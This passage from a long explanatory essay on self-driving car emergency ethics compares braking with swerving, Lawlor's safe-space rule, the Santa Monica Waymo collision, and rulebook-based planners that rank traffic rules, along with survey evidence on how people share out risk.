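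The difference in speed greatly affects a pedestrian's risk of death. Davnall quotes a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander in which the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. She calls the often-repeated figures of an 80% chance of dying at 40 mph and an 80% chance of surviving at 30 mph "a simplification of many different statistics", but they show the same pattern.

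A swerve can also end in a skid or a spin. The car may then strike a pedestrian with its side instead of its bonnet, which manufacturers shape to lift and roll a person out of the way. The car also protects its occupants less well in a side impact. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards on drivers' risk of death. In crashes with a 30 mph change in speed, the risk was 3% in frontal impacts and 25% when another vehicle struck the driver's side. For a 40 mph change, the risks were 17% and 85%. These figures don't measure how often a controlled swerve leads to a side impact.

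Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line gives the lowest impact speed of any option. This holds if the obstacles are about equally far away. If the second pedestrian is well beyond the first, a car that swerves has more distance to slow down and might stop before reaching her.

Her claim about high speeds is weaker. She argues that if a car would still hit an obstacle at more than 50 mph even with the best possible braking, any swerve sharp enough to miss it would be "absurdly risky". At 120 km/h with an obstacle 38 metres ahead, a car braking fully would still hit it at about 50 mph (80 km/h). But the car has 1.14 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.1 m/s², less than 40% of the grip on a dry road. If the next lane is empty, moving over looks much safer than hitting a stationary object at that speed.

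### What the car would have to know

Davnall's other main argument is that, since swerving adds risk, the designers can justify it only if the car can tell that it leads to a much better outcome, which she thinks the car can rarely do.

A car that compares how many people it would hit on each path may get the count wrong, because its sensors look at a crowd from the side and can miss anyone standing behind someone else. If they detect three people on the road and two on the pavement, two more may be hidden behind the two on the pavement. The car also can't tell how vulnerable each person is. A group of sturdy young adults hit at low speed might be more likely to survive than one frail pedestrian hit by a swerving car.

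Some philosophers' examples also depend on whether the pedestrians are drunk, and in one large survey people preferred that cars hit criminals rather than others. The car would have to get such facts from databases and collect them about everybody all the time, because a crash leaves no time to look them up. Davnall objects that this would be a massive invasion of privacy, and that rich people would find ways to feed the system false data. She also rejects the idea that a criminal or a drunk person has less right to life.

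In Davnall's last example, an empty car is driving along a straight road with flat verges when the only person nearby steps out in front of it, so there is no one else's safety to weigh against the pedestrian's. To swerve safely, the car must verify that the grip is even and that the verge has no hidden ditch or bump that could tip it over. It must also predict whether the pedestrian will jump, and in which direction. Davnall thinks few stretches of road would meet all these conditions.

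This is a strong argument against choosing between victims, and against driving onto a verge or a pavement. It is less convincing against moving into a marked, paved lane. A self-driving car has to check whether the next lane is free every time it changes lanes, so it already needs this information for ordinary driving. Davnall makes a similar point when she says that knowing the edges of its own lane adds no risk, because the car could not function without that knowledge.

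### Bends, oncoming trucks and tailgaters

A car that brakes in a straight line on a bend can run off the road or into oncoming traffic. Davnall replies that cars take tight bends slowly, so they need less distance to stop and have grip left for steering. The friction limit supports this in most cases. At 50 km/h on a bend with a radius of 60 metres, a car uses 3.2 m/s² to turn and can still brake at 7.3 m/s². At the same speed on a 30-metre bend, it uses 6.4 m/s² to turn and can brake at only 4.8 m/s², but at 30 km/h it could brake at nearly 7.7 m/s². Davnall suggests that cars drive more slowly in narrow lanes and on sharp bends so that an emergency stop will not carry them out of their lane.

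Lawlor's wording avoids the difficulty. Under his rule, the car should not swerve away from a person "in its path", and on a curved road the car's path is the lane. This is the better instruction for engineers, because the car keeps steering along the bend while it brakes.

Davnall treats a truck coming head-on as a separate problem, because the car's own motion is not the main source of danger. If the truck keeps coming at 50 km/h, it will hit the car at that speed even after the car has stopped. She accepts that mounting a low kerb and then braking may be safer if there is enough distance, but not on a crowded street where the car has nowhere to go. She still recommends starting with hard, controlled braking, because it gives the truck driver more room to correct and a slower car can turn more sharply if it has to.

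The main drawback of sudden braking is that a vehicle close behind may run into the car. Davnall considers this less serious than it seems, because both vehicles are moving at about the same speed when braking starts and the car's boot absorbs part of the impact. The driver behind is also at fault for following too closely.

In one of Davnall's examples, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is tailgating the car. The best response would be to brake gently and drive over the tarpaulin. The car could do this only if it were sure what the object was, and a policy of driving over things that look harmless will sooner or later kill someone. Davnall leans towards braking hard here too, although she admits that there are no easy answers once other vehicles are involved.

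### Whom the car may put at risk

Lawlor argues against swerving for reasons that do not depend on how tyres behave. He assumes the reader would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and argues that cars on a public road should still not do the equivalent.

In his example *Follow the Leader*, set on a British road, seven adults are waiting to cross. One correctly judges that she can get out of an approaching car's lane in time, and runs to the other half of the road, where nothing is coming. Five friends follow her later and more slowly, and end up in the car's path. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

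Swerving left onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving right, even though each would kill one person instead of five. Lawlor explains this by treating certain places as safe spaces, which a car may not drive into at someone's expense, even to save more people. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are the obvious examples.

Lawlor extends the protection to the first runner, though he admits this is more controversial. She had got out of the car's way and would have been fine if nobody had followed her. If cars swerved to reduce the number of casualties, her friends' mistake would get her killed. He therefore counts people as being in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. He accepts that this may vary with each country's traffic laws.

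Lawlor does not rely on the seemingly simpler rule of protecting whoever is not to blame, and his *Freak Wind* case shows why. A gust blows two pedestrians off the pavement into the path of a car, while a third manages to stay on the pavement. The two did nothing wrong, but Lawlor still holds that the car should brake and not steer into the third. A car could hardly detect whether someone stepped into the road or was blown or pushed there, but it has a much better chance of detecting where each person is.

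In another case, a motorcyclist with a passenger runs a red light in front of the car, which could avoid both of them by swerving into a cyclist. The passenger is as innocent as the cyclist. Lawlor argues that the motorcyclist is responsible for her passenger's safety and that the car must not endanger the cyclist, so it should brake and stay in its lane.

Lawlor also counts the inside of the car as a safe space. If five pedestrians run in front of the car on a mountain road, it should not drive off the cliff with its passenger to spare them. The rule limits what the car may do to people, but does not require it to rescue them or to make safe spaces as safe as possible. If another vehicle is veering towards people on the pavement, the car need not risk its own passenger's life by driving into that vehicle's path.

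The obvious objection is that more people die, as in *Follow the Leader*, where braking kills five and swerving would kill one. Lawlor replies that a car that minimises casualties makes careful people's safety depend on how reckless others are, while under his rule they can largely keep themselves safe by staying where they should be. He says only that nobody can rule out that this would encourage everyone to take more care, so that fewer people would die overall. He puts more weight on a moral comparison with a surgeon, who may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, although this would also reduce the number of deaths.

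His version of the oncoming-truck case shows how much risk the rule can impose on passengers. If the car, which carries five passengers, does not swerve, it has a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the car stays in its lane and 0.01 if it swerves.

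Lawlor suspects that most people would at first want the car to swerve, but he rejects swerving. A surgeon may not put an unwilling patient through a procedure with a 1% risk of death to save five others, and Lawlor holds that the same principle protects the pedestrian. The comparison is less persuasive when one choice leads to 180 times as many expected deaths as the other.

Lawlor makes an exception for negligible risks, which he says are far below 1%, but he doesn't give the exact threshold that engineers would need. A car is never completely certain that the next lane is empty, so if the threshold is too low, it will never leave its lane, and Lawlor's rule will in practice be the same as Héder's. None of these rules covers how a car should distribute risk in ordinary traffic, such as when overtaking a cyclist. Other authors prefer a ranked list of duties to a single prohibition.

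### Braking in Santa Monica

When the Waymo car hit the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, it braked and stopped in its own lane, as all three versions of the rule require. Steering would probably not have helped. The empty car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), well below the speed at which steering starts to need less room than braking. According to the NTSB, the girl came out of a queue of vehicles in the oncoming lane, to the car's left, and the car struck her near its front-right headlight. Swerving left would have taken the car towards the queue, and swerving right would have taken it in the direction she was running.

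Only Waymo has given the impact speed of under 6 mph; the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include one. If Waymo's figure is right and the car was braking at 8 m/s², it needed only about another half a metre to stop. The impact would also have had less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, the speed at which Waymo estimates an attentive human driver would have hit the girl. She got up and walked to the kerb. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that fire department staff examined her and let her go.

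Waymo does not name the model behind the 14 mph figure. In slides about the company's safety research, Victor (2021) describes a reference driver called NIEON, who is unimpaired and always has his eyes on the conflict. If Waymo used this model, it compared its car with someone more attentive than many real drivers. But the company describes this driver as "in this same situation", which seems to mean he also approached at 17 mph.

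Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes that part of the comparison. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop. He notes that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he writes that calling such a crash physically unavoidable can "ring hollow", because a careful driver would have responded to the surrounding risks.

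Waymo's own figures support him. As the stopping formula showed, the car would have stopped in time if it had approached slightly more slowly. The modelled human driver reacts later, but would also have stopped before reaching the girl if he had approached at about 12 mph. That estimate follows from the 17, 14 and 6 mph figures if the car and the human brake equally hard, and it is the same for any braking rate.

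Braking greatly reduced how badly the car could hurt her. But the car would have missed her entirely if it had been driving just over 1 mph slower or had started braking about 0.06 seconds sooner. The approach speed mattered more than the braking in the sense that designers can easily lower a car's speed next to a row of stopped cars outside a school, while software that already reacts quickly has little room to brake sooner.

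Regulators have not decided whether the car was cautious enough. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency expects to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Local police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The Straits Times' later report, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

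Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could also show how much of the drop-off scene the car could detect, and how early. That matters because the speed limit alone would not have slowed the car. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices to manufacturers whose driverless cars break traffic laws (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, Los Angeles Times), but a car doing 17 mph on that stretch is within the speed limit. A rule about emergency braking applies only once the child is in the road, so designers would need a separate rule for how fast to drive past places where a child might be hidden.

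## Ranking a few rules for when they conflict

Lawlor would let a car steer around a pedestrian into empty space, but not into somebody else's. He therefore ranks two concerns, with the other person's safety first and the pedestrian's rescue second. D'Amato and colleagues, a group of Ford engineers and the Stanford mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes, add the traffic code and write out the ranking as three rules:

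1. The car keeps its duty of care to all road users.
2. It actively avoids harm.
3. It follows the traffic code.

When two rules conflict, the car follows the higher one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the car can't stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the line, because avoiding harm ranks above obeying the traffic code. If a vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and slow down as much as it can before hitting the pedestrian, because crossing the line would breach its duty of care to the people in that vehicle.

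When no collision threatens, the car obeys the traffic code, even where human drivers routinely ignore it. D'Amato and colleagues argue that lawmakers can then change how every automated car drives by changing the law. But strict obedience can also add risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, and where either keeping to the limit or matching the traffic could make an accident more likely. In such cases, D'Amato and colleagues want developers to raise the problem with regulators instead of choosing which laws to follow.

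### Duty of care and necessity

American states adapt their traffic codes from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. Under it, drivers must stay in their lane as far as practicable, keep a reasonable distance and drive at a reasonable speed. Whatever the other provisions allow, they must also take due care not to hit pedestrians, including those who cross illegally.

California's standard jury instructions cite a 1959 ruling that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid the collision. A car that follows Héder's rule and never swerves could therefore fall short of ordinary care in California when the next lane is clearly empty. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

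A driver who breaks the code to prevent a crash can also plead necessity, admitting the offence but arguing that he had no reasonable alternative. Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions. The defendant must have reasonably believed there was a danger, which he must not have intentionally caused. The danger must have threatened significant harm to him or someone else, and the harm must have been real and imminent. He must have had no other reasonable way to avoid the danger, and he must have committed the offence to avoid it. The harm he avoided must outweigh the harm he caused.

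D'Amato and colleagues model their second rule on this defence. The car may break the code only if a collision is imminent, it can't avoid the collision legally, it predicts that obeying would cause greater harm, and it keeps its duty of care to everyone else. They depart from Florida's conditions in two ways. First, a car that caused the emergency should still avoid hitting people, even if its maker could not plead necessity afterwards. Second, the car does not have to compare the severity of different harms. It only predicts whether a trajectory ends in a collision, because the first rule already forbids passing the harm on to someone else.

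The paper concludes that designers can work from existing law without new legislation. That seems optimistic, partly for reasons it gives itself. An appeal ruling binds only one state, and very few traffic cases get that far. The paper also proposes that courts judge programming decisions by the standard of reasonableness that applies to people, but an engineer who chose a rule years earlier cannot claim to have had only half a second to think.

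### How the planner applies the three rules

D'Amato and colleagues define three zones around the car. If other road users enter the outermost one, the car may have to brake or steer uncomfortably. Inside it lies the duty-of-care envelope, the minimum distance the car owes to others, which depends on its speed, the grip and who the other person is. The innermost zone is the collision envelope, which is the car's own outline plus a buffer for sensor error. If the planner predicts that a person or object will enter this last zone, it treats a collision as imminent and works through four steps:

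1. It looks for a trajectory that avoids the collision, keeps the duty-of-care distance from everybody and obeys the code.
2. If it finds none, it may come closer than that distance to the hazard, meaning the person or object it is about to hit.
3. If it still can't avoid the collision, it may break the code, provided that the trajectory ends legally or in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a standstill.
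4. If no trajectory avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as necessary to make the impact less severe.

From the second step on, the car must not bring anyone other than the hazard inside the duty-of-care envelope.

How often the car may swerve therefore depends on how large the designers make this envelope, and the paper gives no formula for it. Suppose an oncoming vehicle is 100 metres away when the pedestrian steps out, and both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. They will meet in about 3.6 seconds, which may be long enough for the car to swerve out and return to its lane. If the envelope is too long to permit this, the car has to hit the pedestrian, even though a longer envelope makes ordinary driving safer. D'Amato and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires.

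### Scoring trajectories with a rulebook

A person can apply three rules to two options without mathematics, but a planner that compares hundreds of trajectories has to calculate how badly each one breaks each rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for doing this that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

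In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns a score to each possible outcome, including the movements of everyone else on the road. The score is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises the more badly the car breaks it. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, so that a car that has to exceed it briefly still has a reason to slow down again. It would have no such reason if the score were 0 for obeying and 1 for speeding. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps braking even when it can no longer avoid the impact. In Tempe, Uber's software did not brake hard at that point.

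The designers then rank the rules. A rule can rank above another, rank equally with it, or be incomparable to it, which means the designers have not decided which matters more. Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable part of the road and respecting the lane's direction might rank equally. Protecting property and protecting animals might be incomparable.

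The planner compares two trajectories as follows:

*Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better.*

If the designers rank all the rules in a single order, the planner compares trajectories much as one sorts words alphabetically. It starts with their scores on the highest rule and looks at the next rule only if they are tied. Better scores on lower rules can't make up for a worse score on a higher one.

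### An empty lane and an occupied pavement

The three rules of D'Amato and colleagues can be written as a small rulebook. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, and a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead when its brakes or steering take effect. As calculated earlier, the car hits her at 21 km/h if it only brakes, and just gets past her if it steers sharply. The oncoming lane is empty but lies beyond a solid line. A bystander is standing on the pavement, level with the pedestrian, and the car would hit him at about 33 km/h if it braked as hard as possible while swerving.

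The first two rules use the speed of impact as their score. The third uses the distance the car strays outside its lane, which is assumed to be 3 metres for both swerves.

| Manoeuvre | Rule 1: do not hit anyone uninvolved | Rule 2: do not hit the pedestrian | Rule 3: obey the traffic code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the solid line into the empty lane | 0 | 0 | 3 m | Best |
| Brake in lane | 0 | 21 km/h | 0 | Second |
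| Mount the occupied pavement | 33 km/h | 0 | 3 m | Worst |

The planner rejects the pavement under the first rule. The other two manoeuvres tie on that rule, so it compares them on the second. Crossing the line does better there, so the planner chooses it without using the third rule.

If the designers swap the second and third rules, each option keeps the same scores, but the traffic code now ranks above the pedestrian's safety. Crossing the line and braking are still tied on the first rule, so the car brakes because that keeps it in its lane, as the traffic code requires. It hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h rather than cross the line into an empty lane.

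Swapping the first and second rules doesn't change the best choice while the oncoming lane is empty. If a vehicle is approaching in that lane and the car would hit it head-on, the order matters. Under the original order, the car brakes, because braking is the only manoeuvre that involves nobody else. After the swap, braking ranks last because it is the only manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian. The planner then compares a head-on crash, with a closing speed that could approach 100 km/h, with hitting the bystander at 33 km/h. The car mounts the pavement and hits the bystander at a higher speed than it would have hit the pedestrian if it had braked.

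Censi and colleagues produced a similar reversal with the planner of nuTonomy's test car. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was moving at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The impact was faster, but the car was not at fault. A company worried about lawsuits would make the same choice.

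### Relaxing the least important rules first

A rulebook can rank existing trajectories, but the car also needs a way to generate a good one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for this, built at Boston University and the self-driving company Motional. Rules can share a rank, but every pair of rules must be comparable, so the controller can compare any two trajectories.

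Xiao and colleagues illustrate the ranking with three trajectories, a, b and c. Avoiding collisions comes first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last. Trajectory a ends in a collision, so it ranks below the other two, which break only lower rules. To compare b and c, they take each one's worse score on the two second-place rules, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). This is 0.35 for b and 0.4 for c, so b is the best of the three.

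Strict priority settles conflicts between rules of different ranks, but weighing rules of the same rank against each other still requires a common scale. Somebody has to decide, for example, how many metres outside the lane are as bad as driving 10 km/h too fast.

The controller first looks for a way to satisfy every rule within the car's physical limits. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again. Next it relaxes only the second-lowest group, then both together, and so on upwards. The three groups in the example give eight combinations, and only the last four relax the collision rule. Even when a rule is relaxed, the controller keeps the violation as small as it can.

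The number of combinations doubles with each added group. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. Twelve groups give 4,096 combinations, and in a dilemma the controller would have to fail 2,048 times before it relaxed the highest group. A programmer could shorten the search by having the controller first relax everything below that group at once. If that doesn't help, no smaller relaxation will.

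One of Xiao and colleagues' own scenarios shows how a ranking can produce unwanted behaviour. A pedestrian has just got out of a parked vehicle, and the car can't keep the required clearance at normal speed. The controller relaxes the lowest-ranked rule, minimum speed, and the car stops before it reaches the parked vehicle. This is correct according to the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues say it might not be desirable. They relax lane keeping as well so that the car can drive around the parked vehicle, which overrides their own ranking of lane keeping above minimum speed.

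### A guarantee that depends on other drivers

Even a well-ranked list of rules can't stop other people from driving into the car. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if every car followed the same protocol. Each car uses a ranking of ten requirements to choose its preferred action. Cars further ahead decide first. When a lane change would bring two cars into conflict, the one that has gone longer without making progress has priority.

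The guarantee comes from a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. A car may not make any move that would prevent it or another car from carrying out this plan safely. If all cars start with a safe backup plan, every permitted move leaves them with one. Cai and colleagues repeat this argument for each time step to prove that no two cars ever collide.

A car that never moves is also safe, so they prove separately that every car eventually reaches its destination. This proof holds only in sparse traffic, because in dense traffic a ring of cars can block one another forever. They simulated 100 runs on each of three road maps, with more cars than the second proof allows. No cars collided or became permanently stuck, although on the two city maps fewer than half of the cars had arrived when the runs ended.

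The proofs also assume that cars can read each other's intentions without communication errors, that traffic lights control every intersection, that sensors make no mistakes, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. They therefore don't cover one of the most common emergencies, a person stepping out from between two parked vans.

Gerdes states a similar assumption in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He says an automated car that always keeps its duty of care will be in a collision only when somebody else fails in theirs or when something unexpected happens, such as a mechanical failure or a falling tree. The emergency ranking exists for those cases, so a proof that excludes them cannot show whether the ranking is good.

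### When a tiny breach outweighs a large one

A drawback of strict priority is that even a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. In another test by Xiao and colleagues, a car passed slightly too close to a moving vehicle, with a violation score of 0.01 out of 1. The controller found an alternative that kept the full clearance but scored 0.742 on the minimum-speed rule, because the car was far below the minimum speed for much of the time. The alternative still ranked higher, so the original trajectory failed the test.

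Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test could have an undesirably high failure rate, because it fails a trajectory whenever the controller can find one that is even slightly better. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would trigger a closer look. This could help engineers who review trajectories after a drive, but a car in an emergency doesn't have time for it.

Wongpiromsarn has a more general remedy. The designers give each rule a threshold for acceptable risk, and only the excess counts:

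excess risk = risk − threshold, or zero if the risk is below the threshold

All trajectories below the threshold then count as equally good on that rule, and lower-ranked rules decide between them. Suppose that crossing the solid line carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a distant cyclist. Under strict priority the car would have to brake and hit the pedestrian, since braking creates no risk for the cyclist. If the designers accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, the car may cross the line.

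This is a good reply to the objection about tiny breaches, but the same problem arises just above the threshold. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 1.1 in 10,000, the car would again have to hit the pedestrian. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, as with Lawlor's exception for negligible risks.

Thresholds also require the car to estimate risk before it acts, while Censi and colleagues' original rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened. Wongpiromsarn lets designers choose for each rule how to reduce uncertain outcomes to a single number, and this choice can reverse the car's decision. In the pedestrian example, suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that the grip is 8 m/s² and a 20% chance that it is 7. If it steers, it gets past the pedestrian at the higher grip but clips her at almost 50 km/h at the lower grip. If it brakes, it hits her at 21 or 26 km/h. The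 average impact speed is about 10 km/h for steering and 22 km/h for braking, so a car that minimises the average will steer, while one that minimises the worst case will brake.

A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), turns this into an algorithm for choosing how to drive. The algorithm works down the list, moving on to the next rule once it has confirmed that the current rule's risk can stay below the threshold, without trying to reduce that risk further. It can stop at any time and give a bound on how far its answer could be from the best one, which would be useful when a car has only a fraction of a second to act. The bound is reliable only if the designers know in advance how sharply each risk can change when the car alters its plan slightly. This may be hard to establish near a collision, where a few centimetres can separate a near miss from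 an impact.

Engineers can also approximate strict priority with weights. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) multiplies each rule's score by a weight and makes the weights of lower rules so small that their breaches become negligible. It shows that this ranks any two options in the strict order once the weights differ enough. With any fixed set of weights, however, the car could still break a high rule very slightly to avoid a large breach of a lower one. That might produce more sensible driving, but the engineers might not know at what point the car would make that trade-off.

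### Rules that nobody has ranked

If two rules are incomparable, the rulebook may not be able to choose between two trajectories. Censi and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle above both lane keeping and clearance, so stopping is the worst option. But it doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, so it doesn't determine which way the car should pass.

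Censi and colleagues defend this as a strength because a regulator can fix the few priorities that matter and let manufacturers decide the rest. In their test, a car that ranked lane keeping first squeezed past a stationary vehicle, while a car that ranked clearance first crossed the boundary, and both choices were consistent with the shared rulebook.

Wongpiromsarn notes that designers can extend any rulebook to a complete order, which ranks every rule against every other, without reversing any of its existing preferences. She adds that the best trajectory under the complete order is also among the best under the original. According to *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Censi and colleagues listed all the complete orders compatible with a partial one.

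This guarantees that the car will have an answer, but possibly one that nobody has thought about. It hardly matters if two manufacturers order unranked rules about clearance and lane markings differently, but it matters much more if the rules concern a cyclist and a passenger. Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not settle such questions alone. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate. They consider the order of all the rule groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

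A single complete order may not suit every road either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, groups rules so that designers can change their priorities with the driving context, and offers its own orderings only as baselines. Changing the priorities could make a car drive more sensibly, but people on the street would find it harder to predict which rule the car will follow.

The short list of rules from D'Amato and colleagues also has a gap. Suppose two pedestrians step out from opposite sides of the road, and the car can avoid only one. Both are hazards in its path, and nobody uninvolved is nearby. The car must do all it can to make the collision less severe, but D'Amato and colleagues refuse to rank one group of road users above another. Their rules don't seem to determine whom the car should avoid. The designers could add a tie-breaker, such as the lowest impact speed,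 but they would then be comparing harms after all.

### One bystander against five pedestrians

The first rule faces the same objection as Lawlor's, because it requires the car to brake and hit five people in its path even if swerving would kill only one person standing to the side.

D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes". They see driving as a social contract, in which each person accepts certain duties and can count on others to keep theirs. They also cite Judith Jarvis Thomson, who used the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase "Rights trump utility" to argue that a greater total benefit does not justify violating one person's rights. But in the same paper Thomson held that a bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person, so she supports their position less than the citation suggests.

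In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes adds two practical arguments. No one can know how people will move or what an impact will do to them, so a car can't reliably calculate which manoeuvre would kill fewer people. And a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability, because nothing in the social contract justifies that calculation.

The argument from uncertainty is strong when the car compares two similar injuries, and much weaker when it compares five people directly ahead with one at the side. The car already predicts how people will move when it checks whether a swerve would endanger anyone. The liability argument describes what American courts might do, but does not show that they would be right. Juries balance the harms under Florida's necessity defence, so the paper's ban on transferring harm is stricter than at least that part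 of the law.

Gerdes also says that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, which sounds fair if that person was careless. But under the paper's definition, a hazard can also result from a natural event or a failure of the automated car itself. Suppose the car approaches a pedestrian crossing too fast and can't stop for someone who is crossing correctly. She is now the hazard, although she has done nothing wrong, and the car still must not swerve towards anyone else to save her. The rule therefore protects a bystander because he is outside the car's path, as in Lawlor's *Freak Wind* case, not because he behaved better.

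A threshold on the first rule would change the result only if the designers set it high. In Lawlor's oncoming-truck case, staying in lane leads to 180 times as many expected deaths as swerving, but swerving exposes the pedestrian on the pavement to a 1% risk of death. To let the car swerve, the designers would have to let it impose a risk far above what Lawlor calls negligible on someone who is standing where he should be.

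## Weighing risks instead of following fixed rules

A car programmed to compare expected harm would swerve in Lawlor's oncoming-truck case. Goodall set out an early version of this comparison in 2014. His formula scores each trajectory by everything that might happen if the car takes it:

expected harm = sum of (severity of each outcome × its probability)

In Goodall's bridge example, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. Suppose a severe injury counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4 (Goodall gives no figures), with one person in the car and only a driver on the bus. Driving off the bridge severely injures the car's occupant, which scores 10. Hitting the bus head-on moderately injures both people, which scores 8. Squeezing past has, say, a 90% chance of severely injuring both, which scores 18 (90% of 20). The car therefore hits the bus, because that option has the lowest score.

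With one passenger on the bus, the head-on crash scores 12, so the car drives off the bridge instead. If the designers count a severe injury as 15 rather than 10, the car hits the bus. The outcome for the car's occupant therefore depends on how many people are on the bus and on the score the designers chose for a severe injury.

Goodall did not want manufacturers to choose such numbers alone. He proposed that developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists first agree in public on a few principles, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and giving priority to protecting vulnerable people. Where these principles don't settle what to do, the car would use a numerical safety measure, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. Later, engineers could train a neural network on people's judgements of real and simulated crashes, with the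 agreed principles as limits. Eventually the software would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

He wanted this openness partly because a manufacturer could train a network to favour the car's own passengers, and outsiders might notice only from years of crash statistics. As a fallback, he proposed that the car should simply "brake and evade" if the principles conflict, don't cover the situation or leave the right choice uncertain.

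### Sharing out risk in ordinary traffic

A car driving between a cyclist on its right and another car on its left must choose how much room to leave each. Moving away from the cyclist makes her safer and the people in the other car slightly less safe. No collision is imminent, so a rule about emergency braking does not apply. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars distribute risk this way all the time, so "hitting the brakes" can't settle the ethics of driving. They name Davnall among those they disagree with.

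Krügel and Uhl tested what people want with an online survey in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right with a 99-step slider. The chance of a crash was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose as the car moved closer to either side. Any crash would kill everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl varied how many people were in the other vehicles, whether the one on the right was a car or a bicycle, and whether they asked participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

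On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They accepted a higher chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. They moved the car only about two of the 99 steps for each extra passenger. The shift was about the same when they imagined riding in the car, although this meant accepting more risk themselves. In earlier surveys about certain death, people had preferred to ride in cars that protected them whatever happened to others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they have a good chance of surviving, just as someone who expects to get out alive is more willing to enter a burning building to save a child.

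Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088).

Of the 4,104 people who started, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and were included in the results. A follow-up confirmed that participants understood that the middle was safest, so they had not misread the task. But they risked nothing by moving a slider, and the survey doesn't show that people would buy or ride in a car that takes risks for strangers. It does support the claim that minimizing the chance of a crash is itself a choice, and that most people choose differently when they can see who is in the other vehicles.

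This makes the braking rule incomplete, not wrong. Héder, Davnall and Lawlor say what a car should do in the last second or two. A designer could adopt any of their rules and still weigh risks when deciding how much room to give a cyclist.

### A planner that adds up risks

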